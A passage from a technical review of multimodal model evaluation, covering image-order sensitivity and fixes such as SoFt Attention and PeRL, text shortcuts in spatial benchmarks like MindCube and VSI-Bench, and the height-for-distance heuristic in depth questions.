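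Suppose a patch in the first of two images has a weight of 0.6 on its own image and 0.4 on the second. Causal attention keeps the 0.6 and removes the 0.4. With σ = 0.25, the 0.6 stays and the 0.4 drops to 0.1. With σ = 1, both weights stay the same. In the formula as printed, the mask comes after the softmax, so the weights may not add up to 1. Text tokens keep their causal attention. The researchers applied the mixture in every second layer and chose σ for each task using 32 validation examples.

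Average accuracy rose by about 2 to 3 points on multi-image benchmarks for five open models. The best σ depended on the task. It was 0.75 on NLVR2, which asks about pairs of images that are mostly interchangeable, and 0.25 on the video benchmark MVBench. Setting σ to 1 removed most of the gain, and on MVBench it left accuracy slightly below that of the unmodified models.

The effect on consistency was much larger than on accuracy. The researchers shuffled the images several times and compared the answers in the most accurate and least accurate runs. For Idefics2, an open model from 2024, the share of BLINK questions with conflicting answers fell from 41.6% to 12.4%, but average accuracy over the shuffles rose only from 46.9% to 48.6%. Most of the answers that became consistent must therefore have been consistently wrong, or right about as often, on average, as before.

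### Flip rates in 2026

Larger and newer models are less sensitive to order, but they are still affected by it. Facet-Probe, a test that Paruchuri and colleagues ran on 18 models in May 2026, shuffles answer options, images, passages of text, documents in a ranked list of search results, and sequences that mix text with images. The table gives the percentage of questions on which at least one of six orderings changed the answer.

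| Reordered items | Mean of 18 models | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer options | 36 | 11 | 13 | 9 |
| Text passages | 41 | 13 | 24 | 23 |
| Ranked documents | 26 | 8 | 11 | 26 |
| Images | 24 | 10 | 13 | 15 |
| Text and images together | 50 | 25 | 26 | 24 |

Gemini-Pro 3.1 had the lowest average across the five kinds, 13.4%. Its rate was lower for images alone, and mixed sequences raised the average. Another language model judged whether each free-form answer for mixed sequences was correct, which adds some error. In *Do Multimodal LLMs Understand Order?*, Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026) also found that fourteen models were sensitive to the order of text and images in a prompt.

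A flip rate is a share of questions, not of individual answers. If only one of the six answers deviated on each flipped question, a flip rate of 10% would mean that fewer than 2% of all answers deviated. Testing more orderings can raise the rate but never lower it, so results from studies with different numbers of orderings are not directly comparable.

Some flips are noise and would occur even if the image order stayed the same. As a control, Paruchuri and colleagues repeated identical prompts at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness from the choice of words. On medical questions with several images, Gemini-Pro 3.1 changed its answer on 3% of questions when the prompt stayed the same and on 10% when the images changed places. The figures for Gemini-Flash 3 were 10% and 14%. Order therefore accounts for roughly 7 percentage points of Pro's rate and 4 of Flash's. The study had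 no such control for Claude or ChatGPT, so an unknown part of their rates may be noise.

Nearly all the image questions left after screening for phrases like "the second image" were medical. This may explain why MedGemma 4B, a small model trained for medicine, flipped its answer on 19% of them, slightly less than the much more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 21%. Overall, more capable models flipped less, with a rank correlation of about −0.95 between capability and average flip rate.

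Changing the prompt did little for visual questions. Asking the model to restate the evidence in a standard form before answering cut Gemini-Pro's flip rate from 30% to 18% on a set of medical text questions, but the rate stayed at 29% on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures. Taking the majority answer over three orderings raised Gemini's average accuracy from 62.9% to 64.8% across several kinds of reordering. Choosing the best ordering in hindsight would have raised it only to 67.4%, so most of the errors did not come from an unlucky order.

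### Long sequences and scattered evidence

When a prompt contains more images, their positions change, the sequence gets longer, irrelevant pictures appear, and the evidence may lie in several places. Das, Bulat and colleagues (2026) varied these factors separately in *More Images, More Problems?*, using MIMIC, a benchmark built from labelled everyday photographs. They tested three open model families from 2024: LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and InternVL2.

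In one experiment, researchers averaged neighbouring visual tokens so that each image took up less of the sequence. Counting accuracy rose when the sequence was a quarter to an eighth of its original length, even though the models had never trained on such input. Because averaging also removes detail, the researchers ran a control in which they shrank the photographs and enlarged them again, which removed detail without changing the number of tokens. The control did not produce the same gain. LLaVA-OneVision did best when all the images together took up about as many tokens as one or two images normally do.

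Das and colleagues conclude that sequence length, more than the number of images, causes the failures, but their other experiments show that the models also had trouble combining evidence from separate pictures, even when the sequence was no longer. When all the objects to count were in one photograph, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 79% with one irrelevant image to 66.5% with 34. When the objects were spread over two photographs, it fell from 75% to 12.5%, though the longest prompts were about equally long in both cases. Two photographs may contain more objects, which makes an exact count harder, but in a second test that always used seven images and the same total number of objects, accuracy also fell as the objects were spread over more of the images.

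The attention weights suggest where this happens. In LLaVA-OneVision's early layers, image tokens attended substantially to other images, but from about the middle of the network onwards they attended mostly to their own. Das and colleagues used this pattern to modify fine-tuning. They blocked attention between images in the deeper layers while training the model on a mixture of its original training data and 198,000 generated multi-image questions. The 7-billion-parameter model's average MIMIC score rose from 54.0 to 63.8, and its score on MuirBench, an independent multi-image benchmark, from 41.7 to 51.3.

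SoFt Attention adds attention between images and the method of Das and colleagues removes it, yet both report gains. Several details of the second method help reconcile these results. Das and colleagues left the early layers open, and blocking those layers instead gave clearly worse results in a smaller version of the model. Text tokens could still use every image at every depth. The model could also adapt during training, which SoFt Attention does not allow. Neither result shows that a model compares the geometry of two views.

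### Robot videos in reverse order

Image order is sometimes a useful clue in ordinary data, and a model can learn to rely on it. Video frames usually appear in the order the camera recorded them, so if a robot is putting an orange into a cart, the second frame will normally show the task closer to completion.

In *SpatialLogic-Bench*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) used this regularity to test models. They took 28,250 pairs of frames from videos of real robots doing tasks such as packing and ironing, and asked each model which frame was closer to the task's completion. Each model got the pairs once in chronological order and once in reverse. The correct frame comes second in chronological order and first in reverse, so a model that always chooses the second frame scores 100% in the first run and 0% in the second.

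GPT-4o scored 99.8% in chronological order and 53.7% in reverse. Because it missed only 0.2% of pairs in chronological order, it must have been right in both orders on between 53.5% and 53.7% of pairs. On nearly all the others, it chose the second frame both times. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored lower in chronological order, at 82.7%, but scored 77.7% in reverse, so it was right in both orders on at least 60.4% of pairs. The open model PaliGemma scored 4.0% in reverse, close to what the shortcut alone would produce.

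Averaging accuracy over the two orders hides much of this effect. *EgoTSR++* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, reports the average of the two accuracies, their difference, and the lower of the two. GPT-4o's average is 76.8%, but the difference is 46 points and the lower score is barely above chance. The difference alone can also mislead. Yang and colleagues praise 3D-LLaVA for its balance between the two orders, but its scores of 45.8% and 49.0% are slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing, which would be just as balanced.

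The bias persisted even when the two frames were far apart in time and clearly different. At the widest intervals, GPT-4o scored 100% with the frames in chronological order and 58.3% with them reversed. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason before answering, scored 100% and 33.3%. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 100% in both orders, so the frames contained enough information to answer correctly.

Yang and colleagues then added a written description of how the two frames differed. GPT-4o's reverse score rose to 95.2%, which they take as evidence that its main difficulty was perceiving the change. This is consistent with GPT-4o choosing the second frame when it cannot tell the answer from the images. Several open models still failed. PaliGemma reached only 12.2% in reverse with the description, and DeepSeek-VL2 fell from 69.0% to 20.6%. Better perception alone would probably not remove the bias in these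 models. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

### Training on permuted images

Permutation-enhanced reinforcement learning (PeRL) is a training method meant to remove image-order bias. *PeRL* (2025) starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and illustrates the bias with three forest photographs, a reference and two candidates. Asked which candidate was more similar to the reference, the model correctly chose option A. It chose option A again after the candidates were swapped, when the correct answer was B.

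Permuting training images is simple only if the text makes no reference to their order. If a question mentions "image 2" and the images move, either the reference or the answer has to change. *Frame Evidence* (2026), a benchmark for multi-image spatial reasoning, encounters the same difficulty when it removes an image, since "the second image" may then mean a different picture. PeRL describes rewriting the text to preserve its meaning, and it also gives a rule for changing the answer:

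ŷ = S · y + (1 − S) · Λ(y, π).

Here y is the original answer, π the permutation and ŷ the new answer. S is 1 if the answer should stay the same and 0 if it should change, in which case Λ converts it, for example from "A" to "B" when the two candidate images are swapped. GPT-4o sets S based on the question, and a mistake would train the model on a wrong label. For the camera-movement question, Λ would have to swap "left" and "right", not just renumber the images.

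The training data began as 721,000 multi-image examples. The researchers kept suitable question types, and GPT-4o rewrote open-ended questions as multiple choice so that a program could check the answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then answered each question ten times. The researchers used its accuracy to judge difficulty and removed many of the easy questions, which lowered the average accuracy from 0.78 to 0.38. This left 22,000 multi-image examples, to which they added 36,000 single-image mathematics problems.

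Training used GRPO with one change. For each multi-image question, the model produced six answers with the original order and six with a permuted one, and all twelve shared a single baseline:

A = (r − mean of all 12 rewards) / standard deviation of all 12 rewards,

where r is the reward for one answer and A its advantage.

Pooling matters most when a model follows a shortcut. Suppose it always answers "A", which is right in the original order and wrong after the swap. If each order had its own baseline, the six rewards in each group would be identical and every advantage would be zero. With the shared baseline, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the six right answers get +1 and the six wrong ones get −1. Training then makes "A" more likely for the original input and less likely for the permuted one. A general preference for "A" cannot do both, so the model has to use something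 that differs between the two inputs. Consistent with this, *PeRL* reports that ordinary GRPO gave many multi-image examples advantages close to zero, while permutation spread the advantages out.

The ablations separate the effect of permuting the images from the effect of the rest of the training. Every trained version in the table used twelve answers per question, divided among the image orders. Mantis-Eval, BLINK and MMIU contain multi-image questions, and MathVista contains single-image mathematics problems.

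| Version | Mantis-Eval | BLINK | MMIU | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.8 | 55.2 | 52.0 | 68.2 |
| No permutation | 75.9 | 56.9 | 52.3 | 71.8 |
| One permuted order | 76.4 | 58.5 | 54.2 | 73.0 |
| Two permuted orders | 77.8 | 59.5 | 54.6 | 72.2 |
| Three permuted orders | 74.1 | 57.0 | 52.2 | 70.9 |

On Mantis-Eval, nearly all of the gain came from the data and ordinary GRPO. Adding one permuted order raised the score by half a point, or about one of the benchmark's 217 questions. The evidence that permutation helps is better on MMIU, which has 11,698 questions and where permutation accounts for about 2 of the 2.2 points gained. Adding a third permuted order removed the benefit, perhaps partly because the model's twelve answers were then split among four orders, leaving only three for each.

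The mix of training data also affected the scores. Training only on single-image problems raised MathVista to 71.9 but lowered Mantis-Eval to 69.2 and BLINK to 53.2, below the untrained model's scores. Training only on multi-image examples improved both multi-image scores and left MathVista almost unchanged at 68.5.

*PeRL* reports accuracy on the benchmarks but no flip rates. The scores are consistent with a reduction in image-order bias, but they don't measure it. Running each benchmark in several image orders before and after training would have measured the change.

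### Why order robustness is not enough

If reordering the images changes a model's answers more often than ordinary noise would, something other than the scene is affecting them. But as with any invariance test, passing proves little, because many rules that ignore geometry also ignore order. In *OneScene-Bench*, LLaVA-OneVision-2 and Phi-4-multimodal answered "yes" every time when asked whether two views were compatible with the same scene, and scored 50%. Reordering the views could not have revealed this failure.

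Counting provides a less obvious example. Suppose one photograph shows three chairs and another shows four, with two chairs visible in both, so there are five chairs in total. A model that counts the chairs in each photograph separately and reports the larger number will answer "four", whichever photograph comes first. This rule gives the right total whenever one photograph contains every chair, so a model using it can score well without working out which chairs appear in both.

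The answers in *OneScene-Bench* partly fit this rule. When each view contained objects missing from the other, InternVL3.5-38B's answer matched the larger of its two single-view counts on 51% of questions. Its accuracy in this condition was 14.5%, down from 72% when both views showed the same objects. GPT-5.5's accuracy also fell, from 70% to 38.5%, as did Gemini 3.7 Flash's, from 81.5% to 50%.

A model's design can guarantee that image order does not affect its answer. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models via Shared Positions* (2026) gives interchangeable images the same position codes in the language model and blocks attention between them, so each image has the same representation wherever it appears in the input. The question's tokens combine these representations in a weighted sum, which does not depend on the order of its terms. Reordering the images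 therefore cannot change the answer, apart from rounding errors.

This removes the bias whether or not the model understands the scene. But the tokens of one image can no longer use those of another, so all matching of a cup across two photographs has to happen in the tokens that come after the images. The guarantee is also harmful when order matters. Suppose the question is how the camera moved from the first photograph to the second. Unless a label in the text told the photographs apart, the model would receive equivalent inputs in both orders and give the same answer, which would be wrong for one of them. Someone must therefore specify which images are interchangeable before the model runs.

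## Room-layout questions answered without the pictures

A model can answer a question correctly whatever the pictures show if the question's wording gives away the answer. Reordering the pictures will not reveal this, but a blind test, which withholds them, can. Two widely used room-layout benchmarks, MindCube and VSI-Bench, leak answers through their wording, mostly to models trained on similar questions.

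### Four views of a white jar

*Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced MindCube, a benchmark of 21,154 multiple-choice questions about 976 groups of photographs. Many questions are about objects that are not visible in the view the question refers to. In the rotation setting, the camera turns on the spot and takes two to four pictures at right angles. In the around setting, it moves around a row of objects, so objects that appear side by side from the front appear one behind another from the side. In the among setting, it circles a central object and takes four pictures, each with that object in front of a different part of the room.

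One question concerns a white jar. According to its text, images 1 to 4 show the jar from the front, left, back and right, with each camera aligned with the walls. The task is to identify what is to the left of the jar from the viewpoint of image 4. The options are (A) a table with cups on it, (B) a clothes rack, (C) a bed sheet with a floral pattern and (D) a white headboard.

On the benchmark's own map of the room, taking the top as north, the clothes rack is north of the jar, the table east, the bed sheet south and the headboard west. Image 4 was taken from the east side of the jar, so its camera faces west and shows the headboard behind the jar. Someone facing west has south on their left, so the answer is the bed sheet, option C.

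People find such questions easy. Five annotators averaged 94.6% on MindCube-Tiny, a subset of 1,050 questions that most later studies use.

### What the wording supplies

The hard part of a multi-view question is usually working out how the cameras are placed relative to each other. Here the text gives the placement. "Front, left, back and right" puts the four cameras 90° apart, so the view to the left in image 4 is the one straight ahead in image 3. The model only has to recognize which of the four listed objects stands behind the jar in image 3.

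By the same reasoning, in any scene photographed in this order, what is to the left is in the background of the previous picture, what is to the right is in the background of the next one, and what is behind the viewer is two pictures away. This rule is a positional shortcut based on the order of the images, and it would fail if the photographer had gone round the other way. Wang and colleagues rely on the same regularity in the worked solutions they wrote for training, where they state that each picture is a 90° clockwise turn from the one before.

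After training on such solutions, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B applied the rule correctly to the jar and used image 3 to find the answer. But it misidentified the object there as the clothes rack and chose B.

The view words can also mislead a model. "Left" means that the camera stands to the left of the jar. A model that took it to mean that the camera faces left would look for the answer in image 1 and choose the clothes rack too. The rule about neighbouring pictures works for both rotation and "among" questions, but GPT-5 scored 93% on rotation questions and only 34% on "among" questions, where guessing gives 32%. Confusion over the view words is one possible reason for the gap.

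Wang and colleagues recognised that these words might be a shortcut and removed them. This hardly changed Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy, which went from 37.8% to 38.6% before training and from 52.7% to 52.8% after training on questions and answers. A version that had learned to draw a map and reason from it fell from 57.8% to 54.0%, so it may have used the words more. However, the pictures still came in the same order, and a trained model could have learned the arrangement from that order.

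Models that draw a map can exploit another regularity. Their prompt lists the objects to place, which for the jar are the bed sheet, headboard, clothes rack and table. The correct map puts them south, west, north and east, so they run clockwise in the order listed. If all training examples follow this convention, a model can fill in the map by copying the objects in that order.

Wang and colleagues compared training with a fixed order and a shuffled order. Every relation between objects was correct in 89% of the maps with the fixed order and 46% with the shuffled order. Accuracy on the questions was 54% in both cases, so the better maps did not lead to better answers.

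### Blind scores on MindCube

In *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two models on MindCube without the pictures. Guessing scores 33% on this test. The first model was a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B trained on 10,000 MindCube questions and answers. Its accuracy had risen by 15 points, so it seemed to have learned something about space. The second was their own open model, SenseNova-SI, which starts from InternVL3-8B and trains on about eight million examples, including MindCube's training questions.

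| Model | With pictures | Without pictures | Soft circular test | Hard circular test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B trained on MindCube | 51.7 | 50.7 | 45.8 | 23.1 |
| SenseNova-SI | 85.6 | 52.5 | 84.0 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 70.9 | 39.7 | 75.4 | 59.6 |

The pictures added 33 points to SenseNova-SI's score but only one point to the smaller model's, which is within the margin of error for 1,050 questions. Yet both models scored about 50% blind, despite different base models and training data. MindCube's training questions must therefore share patterns with its test questions that help a model answer without the pictures. Gemini scored only about 7 points above guessing when blind, which suggests that a model gets much less from the wording unless it has learned those patterns.

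The blind score suggests that most of what the model learned in an earlier experiment was patterns in the text. Wang and colleagues trained only the language part of Qwen2.5-VL-3B and reached 51.4% accuracy, nearly the 52.7% that came from training the whole model. Training only the image encoder brought no gain. They concluded that the model has difficulty reasoning about the views rather than seeing them, but text patterns may be a simpler explanation. Those patterns seem to lie in the among and around questions, because accuracy on rotation questions stayed at chance.

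Wang and colleagues had also checked whether MindCube needs pictures by replacing them with written captions. LLaVA-OneVision-7B fell from 47.1% to 35.9% even with detailed captions, and two other models also did worse. But none of these models had gone through the training in question, so the check could not show what models learn from that training.

SenseNova-SI's drop to 52.5% shows that it uses visual information, as Cai and colleagues argue, but not what it uses the pictures for. A model that followed the rule about neighbouring pictures would also need to see the backgrounds, so its score would also collapse without them. A counter-heuristic example would show the same room photographed in the opposite direction, so that the object to the left appeared in the next picture instead of the previous one.

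### Rotating the answer options

In a circular test, a model answers the same question several times, with the options shifted by one place each time. The bed sheet in the jar question would be option C, then D, then A, then B. The soft version normally means averaging accuracy over the rotations. In the hard version, the model gets credit for a question only if it is right in every rotation.

With k options there are k rotations, so a model that guesses independently each time passes the hard test with probability

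(1/k)ᵏ.

Guessing passes the hard test 25% of the time on questions with two options, 3.7% with three and 0.4% with four. Guessing scores 33% on the standard MindCube test, which would happen if every question had three options, or if about one third had two and two thirds had four. Guessing on MindCube would therefore score roughly 4% on the hard test in the first case and 9% in the second. A model that always picks the same letter would score zero.

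The Qwen model trained on MindCube lost 28.6 points on the hard test, compared with 10 for SenseNova-SI and 11 for Gemini. Of the questions it answered correctly on the standard test, it got fewer than half right in every rotation, while SenseNova-SI kept 88% of its correct answers. The Qwen model also lost 6 points on the soft test, which suggests that some of the patterns it had learned depended on the position of the answer options.

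Even so, its 23.1% is well above the score expected from guessing. A circular test detects option-order bias but not every text shortcut. For example, a model that has learned that headboards are rarely the right answer will reject the headboard wherever it appears in the list.

### MindCube compared with MMSI-Bench

MMSI-Bench also asks about several images, but experts wrote each of its questions by hand, which makes patterns from templates less likely. Cai and colleagues report scores on both benchmarks:

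| | MindCube-Tiny | MMSI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.0 | 25.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 41.5 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 56.3 | 41.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (November 2025) | 70.9 | 45.2 |
| SenseNova-SI (from InternVL3-8B) | 85.7 | 43.3 |
| People | 94.5 | 97.2 |

SenseNova-SI leads Gemini by 15 points on MindCube and trails it by 2 on MMSI-Bench. Without the pictures, it still scores 13 points above Gemini on MindCube, so much of its lead may come from patterns in the wording. This is uncertain because the questions each model can answer without the pictures may not be the ones on which the pictures help. MMSI-Bench also includes some kinds of question that training on MindCube would not prepare a model for.

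The same training gave very different results with other base models. SenseNova-SI scored 73.8% on MindCube when it started from Qwen3-VL-8B, but only 41.8% when it started from the 2-billion-parameter InternVL3. That is lower than the 8-billion-parameter version scored without pictures. Cai and colleagues suggest that the 2-billion-parameter model is too small to learn changes of viewpoint reliably.

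The frontier scores in the table are about a year old. In September 2026 tests by Rasheed and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra scored within 5 points of people on three-dimensional and multi-view reasoning more broadly. Developers of models trained to represent a scene's geometry also report MindCube scores, which need the same blind check.

### Training a text-only model on the test set

An ordinary blind test measures what a model can already answer without the images, but not what it could learn to answer from similar questions, which on MindCube was the larger part. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose a way to measure this learnable part before a benchmark is released. Their main case is VSI-Bench, which has 5,130 questions about videos of indoor scenes. The questions cover, for example, the number of chairs in a room, the length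 of an object, the order in which objects appear, and the direction of one object for someone standing by a second and facing a third. Nearly all of the wording comes from templates.

The researchers randomly split the questions into five parts, called folds. They train a text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and correct answers in four folds, then test it on the fifth. They repeat this until they have tested on every fold, so the model never trains on a question before answering it. For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability the model assigns to the correct option. For a numerical question, the model gets partial credit based on how close its answer is to the correct one.

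| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| VSI-Bench, numerical | 24.0 | 46.0 | 21.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

In an ordinary blind test, scores were similar on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5) and MMStar (24.2). But training on the other folds raised the text-only model's score by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and only 5.4 on MMStar, whose designers chose questions that need the image. On MMMU, a set of exam-like questions, the text-only model learned almost nothing from the other folds, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image, probably by drawing on knowledge from pretraining.

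Answers in the spatial benchmarks often follow simple patterns. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer 2. In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, a model can exploit the object names without estimating distance. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and a bookcase is never the closer object in the 42 that include one.

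### The random forest and its features

The language model shows how much a text-only model can learn, but not what it learned. To investigate that, Brown and colleagues use a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree splits questions by features the researchers define by hand, and the forest trains in seconds on an ordinary processor.

The features differ by question type. For questions about an object's size, they include the object's name, the average size of such objects in the training folds and how much those sizes vary. For questions about order of appearance, they include how often each object came first, second or later in the correct answers of the training folds. For questions about direction, they include the three objects in the question and its difficulty level.

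Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm along their longest side, with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so a model that always answers "90" will usually be within a few per cent. Ceiling lights are harder to guess, with a mean of 71.8 cm and a standard deviation of 55.8 cm. On size questions, the random forest scored 61.4%, compared with 29.9% for a baseline that uses only the most frequent answers. Almost all of the forest's predictive power came from one feature, the average size of that kind of object.

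It is reasonable for a model to rely on the usual size of a dishwasher, as people do, but this becomes a problem when a benchmark score is supposed to show that the model measured the object in the video. A causally grounded model would give a different answer for an unusually large dishwasher. Brown and colleagues let the benchmark's designer decide whether to rewrite such questions, vary the objects or accept the bias.

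Features like these can easily reveal the answer they are meant to predict. For instance, an early design included how often the correct answer to the held-out question had been correct in the training folds, which can't be computed without knowing that answer. The researchers excluded such features from their reported scores. They also suggest checking that every feature stays the same when the answers in the held-out fold are shuffled.

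The forest scored 43.0% on VSI-Bench, against 34.0% for the frequency baseline. Some of the forest's score came from having questions about the same room in different folds, since one question can reveal part of the answer to another. When the researchers kept all questions about a room in the same fold, the forest's score fell to 38.8%, mostly because it did worse on questions about the order in which objects appear. The language model's gain only fell from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so that gain did not depend much on seeing the same rooms again.

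### VSI-Bench-Debiased

Brown and colleagues then removed questions that were easy to answer from such statistics. VSI-Bench-Debiased, the result, keeps 2,362 of the 5,130 questions. The researchers wrote separate filters for each question type, such as one that removes an object whose size is close to the average for its kind. The share that they removed varies widely:

| Question type | Original | Removed (%) | Left |
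|---|---|---|---|
| Direction, easy | 217 | 2.3 | 212 |
| Room size | 288 | 30.6 | 200 |
| Route planning | 194 | 41.2 | 114 |
| Absolute distance | 834 | 48.0 | 434 |
| Order of appearance | 618 | 48.5 | 318 |
| Counting | 565 | 55.6 | 251 |
| Relative distance | 710 | 56.3 | 310 |
| Object size | 953 | 63.0 | 353 |
| Direction, hard | 373 | 68.9 | 116 |
| Direction, medium | 378 | 85.7 | 54 |

Only 54 medium direction questions remain, so a score near 50% on them has a standard error of about 7 points. Easy direction questions now make up 9% of the set, up from 4%, so a model's overall score can change even if its ability on each type of question has not. For this reason, Brown and colleagues offer the filtered set as a separate test, not a replacement.

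The effect of filtering is clearest on a model trained on questions that follow VSI-Bench's templates. Training LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 such questions about other rooms raised its score on the original benchmark by 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 points without it, so the blind gain was 92% as large as the full gain. On the filtered set, the gains were 17.4 and 11.7 points, or 67%. Filtering therefore reduced how much the model could gain without the video, but did not eliminate that gain.

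Removing questions can change a score even if they are chosen at random, so the researchers also removed a random 54% of the questions. The trained model's advantage from seeing the video stayed at 12.4 points on average, but rose to 16.7 in the filtered set. They also tested an automatic method that removes the questions with the highest scores from the forest, retrains the forest on the rest and repeats. When this method removed the same share of questions, the advantage rose to between 14.1 and 14.7 points, which is more than with random removal but less than with the handwritten filters.

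### Spatial models on the filtered set

Cambrian-S, a video model trained for spatial reasoning, had the highest blind score of the seven models compared. An early version scored 46.9% on the original benchmark without any video, more than several general models scored with video.

| Model | Original, video | Original, blind | Filtered, video | Filtered, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian-S | 66.1 | 46.9 | 58.3 | 32.3 |
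| LLaVA-Video-7B, trained on the templates | 57.1 | 44.7 | 48.7 | 32.0 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 45.3 | 32.5 | 38.4 | 25.1 |
| InternVL3-9B | 43.6 | 32.5 | 41.5 | 28.2 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 37.0 | 25.9 | 31.9 | 20.2 |

Cambrian-S's score fell by 14.6 points without the video and by 7.8 points with it. With the video, it still scored highest of the models in the table, and seeing the video now raised its score by 26.0 points, up from 19.2. Text patterns had therefore inflated its original score, but they don't explain its lead.

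Cai and colleagues ran SenseNova-SI and Cambrian-S with 32 frames from each video. SenseNova-SI fell from 68.7% on the original benchmark to 62.8% on the filtered set, and Cambrian-S fell from 63.6% to 55.6%. Cai and colleagues conclude from the smaller drop that SenseNova-SI relies less on the text. The two drops differ by about 2 points, and with 128 frames they differ by only 1. With 128 frames, Cambrian-S also scores slightly higher than SenseNova-SI on the filtered set (59.9% to 59.7%).

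A drop in a model's score with the video is also an unreliable measure of text shortcuts, since the questions that the filters removed may simply be easier. InternVL2.5-26B lost 6.9 points, more than SenseNova-SI did with 32 frames, although its initial blind score was 14 points lower than Cambrian-S's. Comparing each model's blind scores on the two sets would measure text shortcuts more directly.

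Brown and colleagues acknowledge that some shortcuts remain and that removing questions can create new ones. They did not repeat the stress test on the filtered set. The choice of probe also strongly affects which questions are flagged, so there is no single correct filtered set. In one comparison, the language model and the forest together marked 1,132 questions for removal, with only 68 in common, though they ranked questions by different scores and had different quotas. Replacing Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B as the language model changed about 40% of the 1,000 top-ranked questions. A text-only test also cannot find shortcuts in the pictures.

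### Reasoning step by step

In 2026, Kancheti and colleagues tested models with grey images and also compared direct answers with written step-by-step reasoning on the same thirteen spatial benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy for some of the models they tested.

| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.7 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.1 | 64.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 66.4 | 61.9 |
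| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 65.4 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| GPT-4o | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 69.0 |

Reasoning lowered the open models' accuracy by about 3 points on average but made little difference to the GPT models. Other developers had trained eight versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason. Seven scored below the original model's 62.7%, and the eighth, Vision-G1, beat it by only 0.6 points.

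Part of the loss may come from answers in an unusable form. With reasoning, InternVL3.5-38B scored 12.7% on MMSI-Bench, about half the score expected from guessing. A model that reasoned badly but always chose an option would be unlikely to score so low. MMSI-Bench and MindCube together account for more than half of this model's average loss.

The prompt for the direct answer matters too. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B on MindCube, Kancheti and colleagues found that reasoning lowered accuracy from 43.7% to 40.4%, whereas in Wang and colleagues' study it raised accuracy from 37.8% to 40.5%. The scores with reasoning are almost the same, so the studies disagree about its effect because their scores for direct answers differ.

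Training on written reasoning has also produced mixed results. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it helped. Accuracy on MindCube rose from 52.7% with training on answers alone to 57.8% when the model learned to draw a map and reason from it, and then to 61.3% with GRPO. On VSI-Bench, Cai and colleagues found that it hurt. InternVL3-8B scored 40.6% after training on direct answers to direction questions, but between 17.0% and 31.8% after training on three styles of written reasoning. The reasoning ran to more than a thousand tokens per answer, and they found that long chains often contained contradictions.

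On MindCube, Kancheti and colleagues found that the eight models trained to reason did about as well with grey rectangles as with the photographs, which suggests that reasoning can go wrong by not using the images. The photographs added at most 3.4 points, and four of the models did better without them. Vision-G1, for example, scored 38.1% with the photographs and 42.6% with grey rectangles.

The written reasoning did not reveal that the picture was missing. One CV-Bench question, shown with a grey rectangle instead of its picture, asked where a cave was in relation to some trees. ViGoRL, a model trained to support its reasoning with image coordinates, described a cave entrance near the bottom of the image, gave its coordinates and answered that the cave was below the trees, although "cannot determine from the image" was one of the options.

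## Height in the picture taken for distance

Testing a model without the pictures exposes shortcuts in the wording of questions, but not shortcuts that use the pictures. One of these is to assume that the object higher in the picture is farther from the camera. Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, call this confusion vertical-distance entanglement. They studied it with questions about single images, but a mistake about which object is nearer can also lead to a wrong answer when a question combines several views.

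### Why farther objects usually appear higher

Suppose a camera stands at height H above a flat floor and points horizontally. If its focal length is f, measured in pixels, a point on the floor at depth Z appears below the horizon by

y = fH/Z.

As Z grows, y shrinks towards zero, so the point moves up the picture towards the horizon. A picture 640 pixels wide with a 60° field of view has a focal length of 554 pixels. With the camera 1.5 m above the floor, a point on the floor 4 m away appears 208 pixels below the horizon, and one 8 m away appears 104 pixels below it. Tilting the camera up or down moves the horizon but keeps the two points in the same vertical order.

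For a point at height h above the floor, the formula becomes

y = f(H − h)/Z,

so the height rule can fail when objects are at different heights. A cup on a table 0.75 m high, 2 m from the camera, appears 208 pixels below the horizon. A cushion on the floor 3 m away appears 277 pixels below it, so the farther object is the lower one. Above the camera, H − h is negative and the order reverses. Of two identical ceiling lamps, the farther one appears lower.

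The rule can fail even on a shared floor if it compares the centres of objects rather than the points where they touch the ground. The centre of a wardrobe 1.8 m tall and 3 m away lies 111 pixels below the horizon, while the centre of a 40 cm stool 5 m away lies 144 pixels below it.

### Consistent and counter-heuristic photographs

Min and colleagues sort depth questions by the vertical positions of the two objects' centres. They call an example consistent if the farther object is higher in the picture, counter-heuristic if it is lower, and ambiguous if the centres differ vertically by less than 5% of the picture's height.

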